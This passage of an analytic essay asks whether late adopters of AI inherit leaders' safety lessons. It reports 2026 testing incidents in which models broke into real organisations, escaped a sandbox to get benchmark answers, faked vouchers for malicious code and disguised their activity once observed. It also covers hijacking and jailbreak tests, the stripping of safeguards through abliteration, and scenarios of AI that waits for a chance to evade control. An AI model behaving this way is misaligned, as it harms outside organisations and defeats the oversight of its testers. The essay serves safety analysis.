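Most of the reported break-ins by four developers' models share an origin, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Irregular told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that Google's cases came from the same problem as the other developers' cases. It had earlier told Reuters, in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, that Meta's issue was the "exact same" one that Anthropic had disclosed. Only the Hugging Face break-in and UK AISI's incident had different origins.

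Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that the incidents were mainly a matter of managing a supplier. (Constantin dates them to May, which is right for Google's but not for Anthropic's.) The open connection explains how models from four companies reached the internet, but not why they behaved differently once there. Google's model and an unreleased Anthropic model stopped when they recognised a real company, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and kept attacking.

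Sharing a contractor helped once Anthropic found the fault, because Irregular could correct it for every customer at once, which four separate contractors could not have done. But for months before that, all four developers were exposed to the same mistake, and none of them protected the others by going first. A late adopter that uses the same contractor or software as the leaders inherits any fault the leaders have not yet noticed.

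### The incident after the first disclosure

The UK AISI incident can be used to check whether disclosure changes behaviour, because the test began on 25 July, after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. Most of the other incidents happened before the announcement. UK AISI's test ran until its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no real-world harm.

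UK AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. The lesson of OpenAI's announcement, that a model without its usual safeguards may attack outsiders to finish a task, applied directly to this setup. But the announcement was about models escaping from a sealed environment, so a tester who had left the connection open on purpose could easily have thought that it did not apply.

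Anthropic had identified Mythos 5's earlier attack on 24 July, the day before UK AISI's test began, but did not report it publicly until 30 July. Six days is fast for a public report on a security incident, but this one still came too late for the test.

This is one case, and four days is a tiny part of a six-month lag. An adopter that starts in January 2027 will have had far longer to read the reports and change its practices. But the incident shows that an expert government body can miss a relevant warning in the week after it appears, and that users are less likely to apply a lesson from a set-up that looks different from their own.

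### Why a clean record proves little

In Anthropic's first count, six of 141,006 runs ended in a break-in, which gives a rough rate of one in 23,500. At that rate, an actor that makes 1,000 runs has about a 4% chance of seeing at least one break-in. About 96% of such actors would see nothing wrong and might reasonably conclude that their tests were safe. An actor would need about 16,000 runs to have an even chance of seeing a break-in. After 1,000 clean runs, an actor could rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%, some 70 times the rate Anthropic found.

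If a hundred actors made 1,000 runs each, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them encountered the failure, but on average only about four would. The others would have to learn about it from those four, who might not notice it or might decide, as Google did, that it was not worth announcing.

The 4% figure is uncertain. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise against the same company, so there were three separate incidents, and counting incidents instead of runs would halve the figure. The rate also comes from tests in which people told models to hack something and removed the usual safeguards, so it is weak evidence about ordinary office work.

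The conditions of use matter more than either correction. In UK AISI's test, models misbehaved in 8% of runs, roughly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. The comparison is crude, because Anthropic's total covers many different tests and UK AISI counted unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones. But both involved Mythos 5, and the main differences were the task and the surroundings. Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling depends on later use resembling earlier use, so a late adopter that gives a familiar model a harder task and a more open connection cannot rely on other users' record with it.

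### Failures that give no warning

The late-adopter argument is weakest for failures that have not happened yet. Suppose a fault causes a serious accident once in a million hours of use on average. It has a 99% chance of staying hidden while early holders use the system for 10,000 hours. If it does, and 500 late adopters then run the system for 2,000 hours each, the chance of at least one accident among them is 63%. Each late adopter faces a hazard of only 0.2%, but this is no lower than it would have been without predecessors, because the earlier use did not reveal the fault.

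People who expect to learn from experience hope for warning shots, which are survivable failures bad enough to make people act. Rohin Shah's expectation that researchers would fix problems as they came up depends on something like these warning shots.

In a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, doubted that there would be clear warning shots of an AI trying to seize power. He argued that the range of ability between a system too weak to do frightening damage and one too strong to fail is narrow, so developers might pass through it quickly. He also thought that a system in that range would probably realise it was likely to fail, and so would wait.

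The 2026 incidents support Shah on one kind of failure. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and the term fits because models that could break into a well-defended company did so openly enough to get caught, long before they could do irreparable damage. Developers stopped tests, withdrew a model and changed how they monitor others. Governments responded less consistently. A group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, but in early August the US government told developers that its planned voluntary testing scheme would not cover open-weight models, the kind late hosts use.

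These cases do not refute Kokotajlo's second reason, because the models were not waiting for a better chance to misbehave. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four cases and no attempt to hide evidence. Recklessness of this kind leaves traces, so experience can reduce it. A system that behaved well because it expected misbehavior to fail would leave no incident to investigate.

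There are small signs that models can adjust to being watched. When Anthropic's researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its attack, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answer. In UK AISI's test, after someone publicly challenged its code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Both cases make good behaviour under observation weaker evidence, though neither shows a model waiting for a chance to misbehave.

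If a system did wait until it could succeed, λ would stay near zero while the stakes were low and jump once the system had enough access or ability. Ten thousand hours without a failure among early holders would then be no evidence about the first hour in which the system could do serious harm. A late adopter might be running the system in that hour because the adopter had connected it to something that earlier holders had not.

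## Testing whether safeguards reach late adopters

An adopter that hears about a failure also needs the means to prevent a repeat. After the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic told outside testers to check that a test is offline before starting it, and it introduced monitoring that can stop a model as it acts. A small company that runs a downloaded model can copy the check in an afternoon. The monitoring runs on Anthropic's systems, so the small company would have to build or buy its own.

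### How each kind of safeguard travels

Published methods and tools reach late adopters most easily. Anyone can seal off a test environment, give an AI agent only the access its task requires, or make it ask a person before it deletes anything. These precautions work with any model, and a late adopter can start with the best current version. The late-adopter argument holds for these safeguards, provided that adopters use them.

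Safety training is harder to pass on. It changes a model's parameters so that the model tends, for example, to refuse harmful requests or ignore instructions planted in text it reads. A developer can publish its method, but other developers must repeat the training on their own models and test the result, because a method that works on one model may work less well on another. A host inherits the original developer's training but can undo it, for instance through "abliteration", which alters a model so that it stops refusing requests.

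Some safeguards exist only where the provider runs the model. As UK AISI explains, people reach a closed model through an interface that its developer controls. The developer can therefore filter requests and answers, monitor use, bar customers or withdraw the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended on national-security grounds in June 2026, within days of its public release. Such an order could not have recalled copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

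Corrections depend on the provider in the same way. When the developer of a closed model fixes a fault, it can give every deployer the fix on the same day. The host of an open-weight model has to hear about the fault and replace the model with a new version, and the developer cannot force the host to update.

| Safeguard | Late developer | Host of downloaded weights | Deployer of a closed model |
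|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods and tools | Can copy them | Can copy them | Can copy them |
| Safety training | Must repeat it | Inherits it, but can remove it | Inherits it, with updates |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Must repeat it | Inherits it; reversing it takes more training | Inherits it |
| Filters and monitoring | Must build them | Must build or buy them | Gets the provider's |
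| Withdrawal of a faulty model | Can withdraw a hosted model, but not published weights | Can switch off only its own copy | Gets it from the provider |

Losing one layer of protection can outweigh years of progress on another. Suppose safety training prevents nine out of ten dangerous actions, and the original developer's monitoring stops nine out of ten of the rest. If the two work independently, one dangerous action in a hundred gets through. A host that runs the same model without monitoring lets ten in a hundred through. If better training later halves the number of failures, a host without monitoring lets five in a hundred through, which is fewer than the earlier host but still five times as many as the original developer.

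Testing a model through a provider's website can also overstate its protection, because the service may include safeguards that the downloaded weights lack. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3 in August 2026, cautioned that some of its results on refusals reflected the provider's behaviour as well as the model's.

### CAISI's tests of two followers

CAISI has tested the safeguards in several Chinese open-weight models. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of three from DeepSeek, which included tests for agent hijacking, an accident from the adopter's point of view. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as those based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and passed on users'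 login details.

CAISI also tested protection against misuse by sending the models overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safety training. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The announcement had a political purpose, and the US commerce secretary used it to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But a twelvefold difference is hard to attribute to presentation. Nine months later, the same centre also reported much better results for another Chinese developer.

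That later assessment, of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, tested hijacking more thoroughly. CAISI built a simulated workplace with emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid malicious instructions in them. For each of four harmful tasks and three hiding places, it tried 31 publicly known attacks on one set of examples, then tested the most effective one on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

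CAISI then used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than American closed models. This second test covered only one harmful task and one hiding place, but it better indicates what a determined attacker could do, because a developer can train a model against published attacks without making it resistant to new ones. CAISI had found in earlier experiments that systems that withstand known attacks can still have other weaknesses.

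The test conditions resembled those a late adopter would face. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without adding filters, as a host might, while the American models had the filters included in their public versions. Some of the remaining gap may come from the missing filters rather than worse safety training. An adopter choosing between the two kinds of model would face the same gap whatever its cause.

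GLM-5.2's protection against misuse was uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack on flawed software, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

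SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI developers' safety practices, got a worse result for GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Both sets of results could hold if GLM-5.2 responds to a stated malicious purpose but mostly not to the danger of the task itself.

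### Whether accident safeguards catch up first

CAISI's two evaluations suggest that safeguards against accidents may reach followers sooner than safeguards against misuse. DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack in 2025, while GLM-5.2 resisted every known attack in 2026. But GLM-5.2 still helped with dangerous work that a closed American model would probably have blocked. The reason may be commercial. A business that buys an AI agent suffers when someone hijacks it, so it will pay for resistance. Refusing to build an attack mostly protects people other than the buyer, and it irritates customers who have a legitimate reason to ask.

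However, the two results do not form a trend. The models came from different developers, and CAISI used different attacks and different American models for comparison. It also tested newer models from DeepSeek and Moonshot alongside GLM-5.2, which seemed to resist hijacking better than they did. Some of the apparent progress is therefore specific to Z.ai, and a late adopter who downloads another developer's model cannot count on the same resistance.

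The contrast between accidents and misuse is also weaker than it first looks. GLM-5.2 complied with only a small share of openly malicious requests when jailbroken, which is the closest comparison to DeepSeek's 94%. On that measure, protection against misuse looks far better too. GLM-5.2's remaining weakness is that its safety training covers too narrow a range of dangerous work. The idea that accident safeguards spread first is a reasonable guess with a good economic explanation, but confirming it requires repeated tests of the same developers.

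### Recklessness in followers' models

Resistance to hijacking would not have prevented the 2026 break-ins, in which the models recklessly pursued tasks that testers had given them.

There is less evidence on whether followers' models are more or less reckless than the leaders'. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that leading models differ widely in how they behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. These findings are recent, from December 2026, and more relevant to accidents than a count of refusals.

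The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 used a configuration flaw to leave its sealed test environment and reach the internet during hacking tests in the UK. The model was looking for a benchmark's answers, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). It did no direct harm, but OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July for the same reason.

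Moonshot had little chance to learn from OpenAI's failure. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, and published the weights on 27 July, six days after the disclosure. It could have held the weights back for further tests, but retraining a model of that size in six days would have been very difficult. The case shows that a follower can reproduce a leader's failure within weeks, before anyone has a tested remedy to copy. It does not show that Kimi K3 is more reckless than the leaders' models, some of which did worse things.

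Kimi K3's lack of refusals adds to the risk of accidents. In a few preliminary tests, UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks on software or break into simulated networks. OpenAI had turned off some of its models' safeguards before the Hugging Face break-in, and someone who uses Kimi K3 for an honest security test starts in a similar position by default.

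### Leaving the dangerous ability out

A developer can also limit accidents by making a model less capable of serious damage. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes in detail how Moonshot tried this with the model of the same name. The model's hacking ability rose steadily as training continued. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

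Moonshot then measured how the cuts affected the model's ability to exploit recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of it. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, the published version on 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 on 33.3%. The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3.

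This safeguard reaches late adopters because it is part of the published weights. A host cannot undo it by abliteration, which removes refusals, because the model lacks some of the skill itself. Someone would have to train the model on hacking material again. But a model that succeeds four times out of five could still do great damage if it misbehaved. Late adopters can also choose a different model. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

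Moonshot says it aims not to extend the frontier of hacking ability with its open-weight models. It says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule gives defenders some time to prepare, but it sets no upper limit on how dangerous a published model may be, because Moonshot can publish more dangerous models as closed models improve.

Leaders' safeguards may also have limited what Moonshot's earlier model could learn. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than expected from its general scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers, so few would have ended up in Moonshot's training data. If so, Moonshot inherited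 some of the leaders' protection without choosing it. That protection didn't last, because Moonshot's own training produced a model far better at hacking about three months later.

### What the Safety Index grades

Tests of models leave out much of what developers do, such as how they look for dangers before a release and who can stop the release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on these practices. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies with 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades, which the institute converted into numbers (F is 0, C is 2 and A+ is 4.3) and averaged.

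| Company | Overall score | Grade for risk assessment | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The three companies closest to the frontier have the highest scores, and most of the others score far lower. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a safety framework, which is a plan for when and how a company will respond to dangerous abilities in its models. Distance from the frontier doesn't fully explain the scores, since xAI has published a framework and still scored lower than two companies without one.

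The gap is much narrower for current harms, which depends partly on how models perform in safety tests. Z.ai's C− there is close to Google DeepMind's C, although Z.ai has an F for risk assessment. This is consistent with CAISI's results for GLM-5.2. A follower may release a fairly well-behaved model without doing much of the work that would reveal its less obvious faults. (The index leaves out Moonshot, although it made the leading open-weight model of late 2026.)

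Companies earn credit in the index for protecting whistleblowers, signing voluntary codes and answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. These practices may well prevent accidents, but the index does not measure how many, so Anthropic's score being eight times Mistral's does not mean that Mistral is eight times as likely to cause an accident. The institute also acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor safety practices from poor disclosure. A careful company that publishes little would therefore get a low grade.

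The break-ins show that companies with high grades can still have accidents. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic's and Google's models had entered real organisations' systems and OpenAI's agents had attacked the software library RubyGems, but these cases became public only from late July, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Models from these high-scoring companies may have caused more known accidents partly because they are more capable, and because the companies run more hacking tests and keep better records. The index is fair evidence that followers have not copied the leaders' more demanding practices, but how much this raises their hazard is still unknown.

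### Why followers might adopt safeguards, or not

A leader that fears accidents by other developers has a reason to share safety knowledge, even with careless rivals. A careless developer does not want to lose control of its own model, so it will often fix a fault if it learns the cause and how to fix it with little effort. The leader would still need to be selective. It could publish its safety methods widely, share some evidence of its models' capabilities only with cautious developers, and keep its weights secret, since releasing them would help careless developers catch up.

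These kinds of information overlap in practice. A report that a model escaped from a sealed environment warns other developers, but it also shows them what such a model can do. A method for keeping agents on task makes them both safer and more useful, which may encourage people to give them riskier work.

The price of a fix matters as much as its quality. If a fix prevents 90% of accidents but only half of followers adopt it, the average hazard falls by 45%. Perfecting the fix would raise that reduction to only 50%, while making it cheap enough for every follower to adopt would raise it to 90%. When there are many followers, even a small cost can leave some without the fix. If each of thirty followers independently has a 90% chance of paying for it, three on average will go without, and the chance that all thirty adopt it is only about 4%.

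Commercial pressure makes developers fix faults that customers notice, such as an agent that sends passwords to strangers. It gives them less reason to look for a fault that appears once in a million hours, or for signs that a model behaves well only when observed. Training a model against known misbehaviour may even teach it to hide the rest. A follower can therefore stop working on safety once its model is safe enough to sell, well before the model is safe enough for high-stakes work.

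Followers also have less money and time for safety. A team that tests for rare dangers takes a larger share of a small company's budget than of a leader's. A developer may have the best open-weight model for only a few weeks before a rival overtakes it, so delaying a release for safety testing could use up much of that lead. Z.ai published coding scores for GLM-5.2 but no results of its own for hijacking or refusals.

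Still, followers have made some sacrifices for safety. For example, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, and Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Both measures concern hacking, which worries governments and is easy to test, so they are weaker evidence that followers would do the same to prevent less visible accidents.

Competition can weaken the leaders' safeguards as well. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous, and some had made theirs depend on what competitors do. If leaders relax their standards because followers have lower ones, a late adopter that copies the leaders faithfully will copy the weaker standards.

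## Testing whether outside defences are ready in time

A late adopter with a poorly protected model may still do little harm if everyone else has prepared. Suppose an AI agent at a small company strays from its task and tries to enter a hospital's network. Today it might get in through an unrepaired flaw and damage patient records. Two years later, the same agent might fail to get in because the hospital has repaired the flaw, or do less damage because a monitoring system cuts it off within minutes and staff can restore the records from backups.

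This benefit extends even to adopters that safeguards miss, such as a host that has stripped the safety training from a downloaded model. But it depends on hospitals, software makers and governments putting defences in place before the adopter starts using AI.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* gives the fullest account of this idea. It responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI away from malicious users by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner thinks this cannot work for long because, although the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive to train, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast once someone has reached it. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple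 of years later.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give an example. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs always fell tenfold in two years, a capability that first cost C dollars would come within a budget of B dollars after

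2 × log₁₀(C / B) years

If costs fell tenfold every two years, a $100 million capability would be affordable for an organisation with $1 million after four years and for a person with $10,000 after eight. The evidence for this rate is thin, since it comes from one company's claim about one model. Hosts also need not wait at all once someone publishes the weights.

Restricting a fixed capability means policing more and more people. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She would rather accept that the capability will spread and use the time before it does. Her "adaptation buffer" starts once people can clearly foresee what malicious users will soon be able to do with AI, and lasts until that capability is widely available.

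Defenders have a longer buffer if testers forecast a capability earlier or if developers delay releasing models for a limited time. Suppose a capability reaches open-weight models six months after its first release. If testers recognise it only two months after that first release, defenders have four months to prepare. If testers foresee it three months before the first release, defenders have nine months, and a two-month delay in publishing the weights gives them eleven.

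The buffer can also shrink from either end. Some testers said in July 2026 that they were getting far less time to study models before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). That makes early warnings less likely. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe "non-model gains", improvements in capability that do not come from a better base model. Toner worries about a sudden gain of this kind, from a new technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. Defenders would then lose the buffer all at once, without a new model to serve as a warning.

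### How far the argument covers accidents

Toner limits her argument to misuse. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to criminals using new tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that adaptation would prevent a loss of control. She also doubts that adaptation would be enough to handle misuse if AI advanced very quickly and several threats arrived together.

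Many accidents fall between these two cases. A reckless agent that breaks into a company exploits the same flaws as a thief, so defenders who know what the model can do can prepare for both at once. But a system that deliberately evades human control might find ways round defences designed for human thieves. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that there are no historical examples of an AI takeover to study, so people must rely on extrapolation, analogies and thought experiments to decide which defences they need.

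Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to sort the possible defences. They trace harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation leaves development and spread as they are and acts on the last three stages. Avoidance makes dangerous use less likely, defence makes it less likely that such use causes the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. Expected harm is the product

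chance of dangerous use × chance that it causes harm × size of the damage

If measures at each stage halve one of these quantities, expected harm falls to an eighth. Remedies mostly leave the hazard p unchanged because an accident still happens. They lower p only when they keep the damage from becoming serious.

In Bernardi and colleagues' loss-of-control example, people lose control gradually and without anyone intending it. Institutions hand decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, until AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and people cannot effectively oversee them. To avoid this, governments could restrict automation in critical roles until a system has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines. For defence, the researchers suggest human approval of important decisions, audits and protection for whistleblowers. For remedy, government agencies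 could remove harmful AI decision-makers from their roles, and institutions could share incident reports.

They offer these as illustrations and don't claim that any would work. Most need new laws or institutions, which rarely appear within six months. Society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers. The remedy also assumes that people can still remove the AI, which they could not do after the irreversible loss of control that worries Toner most.

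Measures against misuse vary in how much they help with accidents.

| Measure | Against a malicious user | Against a straying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties | Can deter | Cannot deter the agent, but may make its owner more careful |
| Strong passwords and a second login check | Helps | Helps, unless the agent already has valid access |
| Repairing software flaws | Helps | Helps in the same way |
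| Monitoring for intruders | Helps | Helps, especially if the agent does not hide |
| Human approval of high-stakes decisions | Little help if the user is the one approving | Helps if the person understands the decision |
| Backups, spare capacity and repair plans | Helps | Helps if the damage is reversible |

Locks and repairs help prevent accidents only when the agent has to cross a boundary to do harm. If a power company gives an agent control of its grid and the agent overloads a line, stronger passwords make no difference because the agent already has access. Backup power at the local hospital would still reduce the harm.

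Agents crossed boundaries in the 2026 testing incidents, and outside defences did not always detect them. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems, but two of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered did not.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* extends this reasoning to rogue AI. If AI could do enough to secure the world's software, it would be much harder for a rogue system to copy itself elsewhere or break into other people's computers. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in Asterisk, Arvind Narayanan recommends assuming that every model can escape and reproduce itself. He fears that if safety depends on preventing this, a failure will come suddenly, before society has built up an "immune system" by dealing with smaller ones.

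### Giving defenders a head start

In 2026, Anthropic tried to use an adaptation buffer deliberately. On 7 April, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before models of similar ability became common. The project was a response to misuse, but fixing a flaw also prevents a straying AI agent from exploiting it.

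Finding flaws was the easy part. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repair was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. By late May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to fix, but that average leaves out the slowest cases because it can include only flaws already fixed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes.

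The gap was still wide in November. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count, which stood as follows on 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

(More than half of the reports went to maintainers directly, without the firms' review, so some may be false alarms.)

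Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, judged the same project more harshly, based on its public ledger. He counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 since early September.

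*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains most of the difference between the two counts. The 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better guide to safety, because a fix protects users even if nobody answers the report. Neither count includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, so both understate what the project has achieved.

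Still, maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the reported flaws, or 4% by VulnCheck's count. They had produced 629 fixes in the seven months since the launch, and at that average rate the other 4,458 would take about four more years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because more than three-fifths of the ledger's entries were less than eight weeks old and some of the reports need no fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. But sorting out such reports also takes maintainers' time.

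VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Perhaps most of the unrepaired flaws matter little. The slow repairs would then be less alarming, but the repairs already made would also be less valuable. The count is weak evidence about accidents, since an agent might stumble on a flaw that criminals have had no reason to use.

### From a fix to a protected hospital

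A released fix protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws known to be under attack (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). They may take longer to patch flaws that nobody is exploiting yet. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that attackers can use published fixes to attack users who have not yet received them.

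Defenders got Mythos Preview on 7 April. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind, appeared around the end of August, a diffusion lag of about 145 days. If a fix takes two weeks and installing it takes 87 days, about 44 days remain for finding the flaw, confirming it and reporting it. A well-staffed company could do that in time for many flaws.

Software makers customarily have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public. If a maintainer used all 90 days and installing the fix took another 87, a flaw reported on the first day would stay open for 177 days, about a month too long. Many reports came much later, and about 88% of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still not fixed two months after GLM-5.3 appeared.

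The buffer was therefore long enough for a large company to repair its own products, but too short for much of the open-source software that other organisations depend on. An adopter that starts a year later will benefit from many more repairs. For the first hosts of an open-weight model, outside defences justify only a small reduction in estimated accident risk, and the size of that reduction depends on whose systems their agents might reach.

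Partial repairs may protect better against accidents than against attackers. Suppose a network has ten flaws that a model could exploit, and each has a 90% chance of having been repaired. A determined attacker who tries all ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of getting in, while an agent that gives up after trying two has a 19% chance. The difference shrinks if the agent is persistent, like the OpenAI models that found a new way out after responders had closed the others.

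Some defences work without anyone finding or repairing a specific flaw. Anthropic's May update recommends safer default settings, a second login check and thorough logs, partly because they help even when a fix comes late. A second login check can stop an agent that has obtained a password, and a hospital can introduce one without waiting for a volunteer to rewrite code. Such measures have the best chance of being ready within six months, though they were already standard advice before 2026, and many organisations had not adopted them.

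Response plans also help when no one fully understands the cause of an accident. Toner suggests preparing for recovery from major cyberattacks across the whole economy, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest drills for restarting a power grid. These plans work best for one accident at a time, but if many hosts run copies of a model with the same fault, several accidents may happen at once and overwhelm responders. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical flaws in October that strained emergency security teams. He thought the system seemed to be working, since more people and money were going into repairs, but the strain also suggests that the teams had little spare capacity.

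### Whether defenders' stronger AI is enough

If late adopters run models six months behind the frontier, defenders can use newer ones to find and repair flaws before the older models can exploit them. This advantage should last as long as the lag does. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage this use of newer models, and Anthropic describes Glasswing as giving the most important defenders an "asymmetric advantage".

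Older tools that automatically search software for flaws are a precedent. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan note that these tools have outperformed people for years and that anyone can download them. The tools came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan also recall an earlier period when teenagers could bring down major websites, and they expect that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time. Late adopters of a new capability are likely to start using it during such a period.

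Toner thinks using frontier models against weaker ones can work to some extent in some cases, but she treats it as only one part of using the buffer. Bergal's 2020 scenario raises the same doubt for far more capable systems. In it, the first safe AGI has too small an advantage to protect against the unsafe AGI that follows. Even a defender with the better model must protect every important system, because one weak system may be enough for an accident.

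The repair figures support their caution, because better models found possible flaws faster than people could check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20% of flaws on one academic test in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Yet the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws, because the reviews had to be done by people.

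AI could also write the fixes, but results so far are mixed. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested whether two leading models could repair six serious and complex flaws. Few of the repairs closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved, which was the standard for success. The models often closed only some of the routes or added fragile checks that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models have since appeared. Businesses fixing their own code, a simpler arrangement, had more success, using Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The obstacle in open-source software may therefore be a shortage of people with the time and authority to accept repairs, which a more capable model would only partly relieve.

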